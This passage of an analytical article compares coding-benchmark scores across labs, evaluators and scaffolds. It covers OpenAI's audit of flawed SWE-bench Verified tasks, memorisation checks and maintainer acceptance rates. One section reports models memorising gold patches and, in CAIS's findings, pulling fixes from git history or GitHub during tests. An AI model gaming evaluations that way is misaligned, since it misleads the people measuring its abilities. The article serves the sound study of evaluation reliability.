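| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | 80.6% | 78.8% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 87.6% | 82.0% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 88.6% | 88.6% | None |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 95% | 95.0% | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 Jul 2026 | 96.0% | 97.0% | None |

The lab scores for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from Digital Applied (2026), an article on Anthropic's June system card (the report a lab publishes on its tests of a new model). The Opus 5 score comes from that model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

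Opus 4.5's lab score is four or five tasks above the 80% line, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was six tasks short of it at Vals AI. The standard error on each score is just under 2 points, so with a slightly different set of tasks, a model could easily have first reached 80% on a fixed scaffold in February instead of April.

### Rankings that change with the evaluator

Two evaluators can rank the same models differently even when both use mini-SWE-agent. Vals AI scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 78.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 76.4%. In a run that SWE-bench's developers published in February 2026, Opus 4.5 scored higher, at 76.8% to 75.6% for Opus 4.6, as Willison pointed out.

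Those leads amount to nine tasks and six tasks, so either could be luck.

The settings may differ as well. The chart from SWE-bench's developers labels Opus 4.5 as "high reasoning" but gives no effort level for Opus 4.6. Their scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, has also changed. Version 1 extracted commands from the model's text, while version 2 has the model send them as tool calls. The developers warn that results from the two versions are not necessarily comparable because of this change.

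Another reversal looks better supported. In Wizwand's list, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beats MiniMax-M2.1, a Chinese open-weight model, by 1.2 points in SWE-agent and 3.6 in OpenHands, but trails it by 2 points in mini-SWE-agent. MiniMax-M2.1 also leads in Vals AI's mini-SWE-agent runs, by 74.8% to 70.0%. Mini-SWE-agent's bare command line therefore probably suits MiniMax-M2.1 better, and which model scores higher on these tasks depends on the tools they are given.

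### Two rules for choosing a scaffold

Epoch AI says that one standard scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, is usually enough to compare models, but that finding out how much the best AI systems can do requires leading products such as Claude Code. With a standard scaffold, Opus 4.7 was the first model to reach 80%, in April 2026. If the best systems include any setup a lab can build, AI passed 80% by November 2025.

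The first rule risks giving models unfamiliar tools, and the second risks tuning to the test. Epoch notes that both approaches also take extra engineering and make results harder to reproduce. Even with a fixed scaffold, an upgrade can make old and new scores incomparable. Since Epoch's rebuild, v1 scores from 2025 can't be compared directly with v2 scores.

The second rule is hard to follow because nobody knows in advance which setup is best. GPT-5.5, for example, did worse in OpenAI's own Codex than in mini-SWE-agent, so an evaluator who wants to measure the best current performance has to try several setups.

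Either rule gives a usable answer if the reader applies it consistently, but mixing them can put models in the wrong order. For example, OpenAI's 80.0% for GPT-5.2 is higher than Vals AI's 78.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini 3.1 Pro leads by 0.6 points when both scores come from the labs and by 3 points when both come from Vals AI.

### The gap closes as the test runs out

By September 2026 the 80% mark no longer separated the leading models. Claude Opus 5 was first at Vals AI with 97.0%, and six other models scored 95% or more. The first of these seven solved only ten more tasks than the last. Their prices varied much more. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 scored 96.4% at 10 cents a task, while Opus 5 cost $1.29 a task. Vals AI then archived the test.

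Opus 5 solved 103 more tasks than Opus 4.5. More than half of that gain came from tasks rated at 15 minutes to an hour, where the resolve rate rose from 75% to 97%. On the 42 tasks rated at one to four hours, the rate rose from 40% to 90%.

Anthropic reports an average score of 96.0% for Opus 5 over five runs, 1 point below Vals AI's score. That difference is small enough to be chance. Their scores also agree for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so the gap has closed for Anthropic's models.

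Opus 4.7 scored 5.6 points lower at Vals AI than at Anthropic, but six weeks later Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% at both. Opus 4.8 therefore beat its predecessor by 1 point in Anthropic's results and 6.6 points in Vals AI's. The gap may have closed because Opus 4.8 has a higher default reasoning effort, since Vals AI runs each model on its provider's default settings and Anthropic uses maximum effort. Opus 4.8 may also be better at working from a bare command line.

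There is also less room for a gap near the top, since a model at 97% can gain at most 3 points from a better setup. We can't tell from Epoch AI's own runs whether the gap has closed there too, because the best score on its list is still Opus 4.7's 83%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores by February 2026, when it published an audit of the test. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and another team checked every problem they flagged. OpenAI concluded that 82 of these tasks (59.4%, or about 16% of the full set) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

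Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, an interview with two OpenAI researchers, divides the flaws into two main kinds. Tests for 49 tasks were too narrow and rejected valid solutions. For example, the tests for one task from the code-checking tool pylint look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions. Tests for another 26 tasks were too wide and checked for features the issue did not ask for. One task from the mathematics library sympy describes a single fault in a function, but its tests cover three. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous problems.

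Epoch had estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks were flawed. OpenAI's higher figure may be partly due to its method. Olivia Watkins, one of the researchers in the interview, said that flaws are much easier to find by looking at a strong model's attempted solution than by reading the task alone. OpenAI also audited only the tasks that o3 found hard, so the other 362 could also contain flaws.

If all 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Until April 2026, no score in the table above was higher. But Opus 5 scored 97%, which means it failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82.

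### How models pass tests that look impossible

The models may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. One Django task requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about each task for up to 15 turns, to elicit memorised details. All three reproduced fixes or exact details for some tasks. When prompted with the number of the Django username task, Gemini 3 Flash produced both corrected lines of the gold patch, including the change to `\Z`. OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so its results show that memorisation happens but not how many points it adds.

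Anthropic tried to measure how memorization affected Mythos Preview's score. Anthropic had a Claude model compare every solution with the gold patch and estimate the probability that the solution came from memory, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A second check looked for copied comments. Anthropic then removed every task on which either check had flagged any model, and scored the models again on the remaining tasks.

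At its main setting, Anthropic's memorisation check removed 8 to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench tests. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6, which was 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement, but acknowledged a pattern consistent with some memorisation. The older models did worse on the flagged tasks, which suggests that those tasks are harder, yet Mythos Preview did about as well on them as on the rest.

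The check can miss a model that remembers only a name such as `edit_only` and writes its own code around it, because the result may look nothing like the gold patch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 refers back to the Mythos Preview check, and the entry for Opus 5 on this test doesn't mention a new check.

Models might also guess what the tests require. Blind guessing would not be enough, because a model with a 30% chance on each of the 82 tasks would pass about 25, far fewer than 67. But a model can make informed guesses by following a project's conventions. `get_annotation` is a natural name for a function that reads Python's type annotations, and a commenter on Hacker News suggested that Claude is good at matching a project's style. Guessing names helps less with the 26 tasks whose tests are too wide, yet Opus 5 passed at least 11 of those. A model could still pass some of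 them by also fixing related faults, as in the sympy task, where all three faults are in the same function.

Another possibility is that the setup leaks the real fix to the model. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents cases where models taking a newer test found the fix in the project's git history or downloaded it from GitHub. Epoch blocks both routes. Vals AI says it uses isolated cloud sandboxes but doesn't say whether it deletes later commits from the git history. However, a leak at Vals AI alone would not explain why Anthropic got nearly the same score.

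Finally, the audit may have been too strict. METR had project maintainers review 31 code changes, covering 27 tasks, that had failed the automated tests. The maintainers found that the tests had wrongly rejected a change on only one task. This is weak evidence against OpenAI's figure, because the sample is small and a change can fail a badly written test and still be wrong. But Opus 5 passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks, so those were not impossible for it, whatever helped it pass them.

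The models' familiarity with these 12 projects, from training on their code and release notes, is probably the largest part of the explanation. It accounts for details that no issue mentions, and OpenAI found GPT-5.2 using it. The newer models are also better programmers. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks written from scratch to avoid contamination, Opus 5 scored 68.8% and Opus 4.8 59.0%. So the rise on SWE-bench Verified reflects real progress, but 97% overstates how often a model would fix a similar issue in a project it had never seen.

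### Would the projects accept the code?

Passing the tests is also easier than getting code accepted into a project. In METR's review of Epoch's v1 runs, four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest judged 296 AI-written changes as they would any other contribution. The changes came from five models, ranging from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change.

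Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes. The projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers accept a model's changes on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%.

After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 35 points without it. Roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or did not fix the issue. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of the Anthropic models, even though it passed almost as many tasks as the best of them.

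METR warns against reading this as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a change after review. Better prompts might fix many of the style problems. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use. No model in the study is newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so readers can't simply subtract the 24 points from a 2026 score.

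METR also found that acceptance was rising about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. This result is much less certain. When METR kept only the models that were the best available when they were released, the difference fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

### The same disagreement on SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI now recommends SWE-Bench Pro, Scale AI's harder test, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI found much less contamination in it, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But the labs and outside evaluators still get different scores on it.

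CAIS ran several models in Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line, and ran OpenAI's models in Codex as well.

| Model | Lab score | CAIS, Terminus-2 | CAIS, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 37.4% | 52.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | 51.4% | Not given |

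The scaffold matters most for the smallest model. Switching to Codex closes almost all of GPT-5.4 nano's 15-point gap, but only about 4 points of the full GPT-5.4's 7-point gap. At Vals AI, however, Codex lowered GPT-5.5's score on SWE-bench Verified, so the best scaffold for one test may not be the best for another.

CAIS fixed the leaks it had found but warns that stronger models may discover others. It does not explain why Opus 4.6 scored 3.3 points higher in CAIS's plain setup than in Anthropic's. Which company is ahead depends on whose scores are used. GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points on the labs' figures but trails it by 6.2 points on CAIS's.
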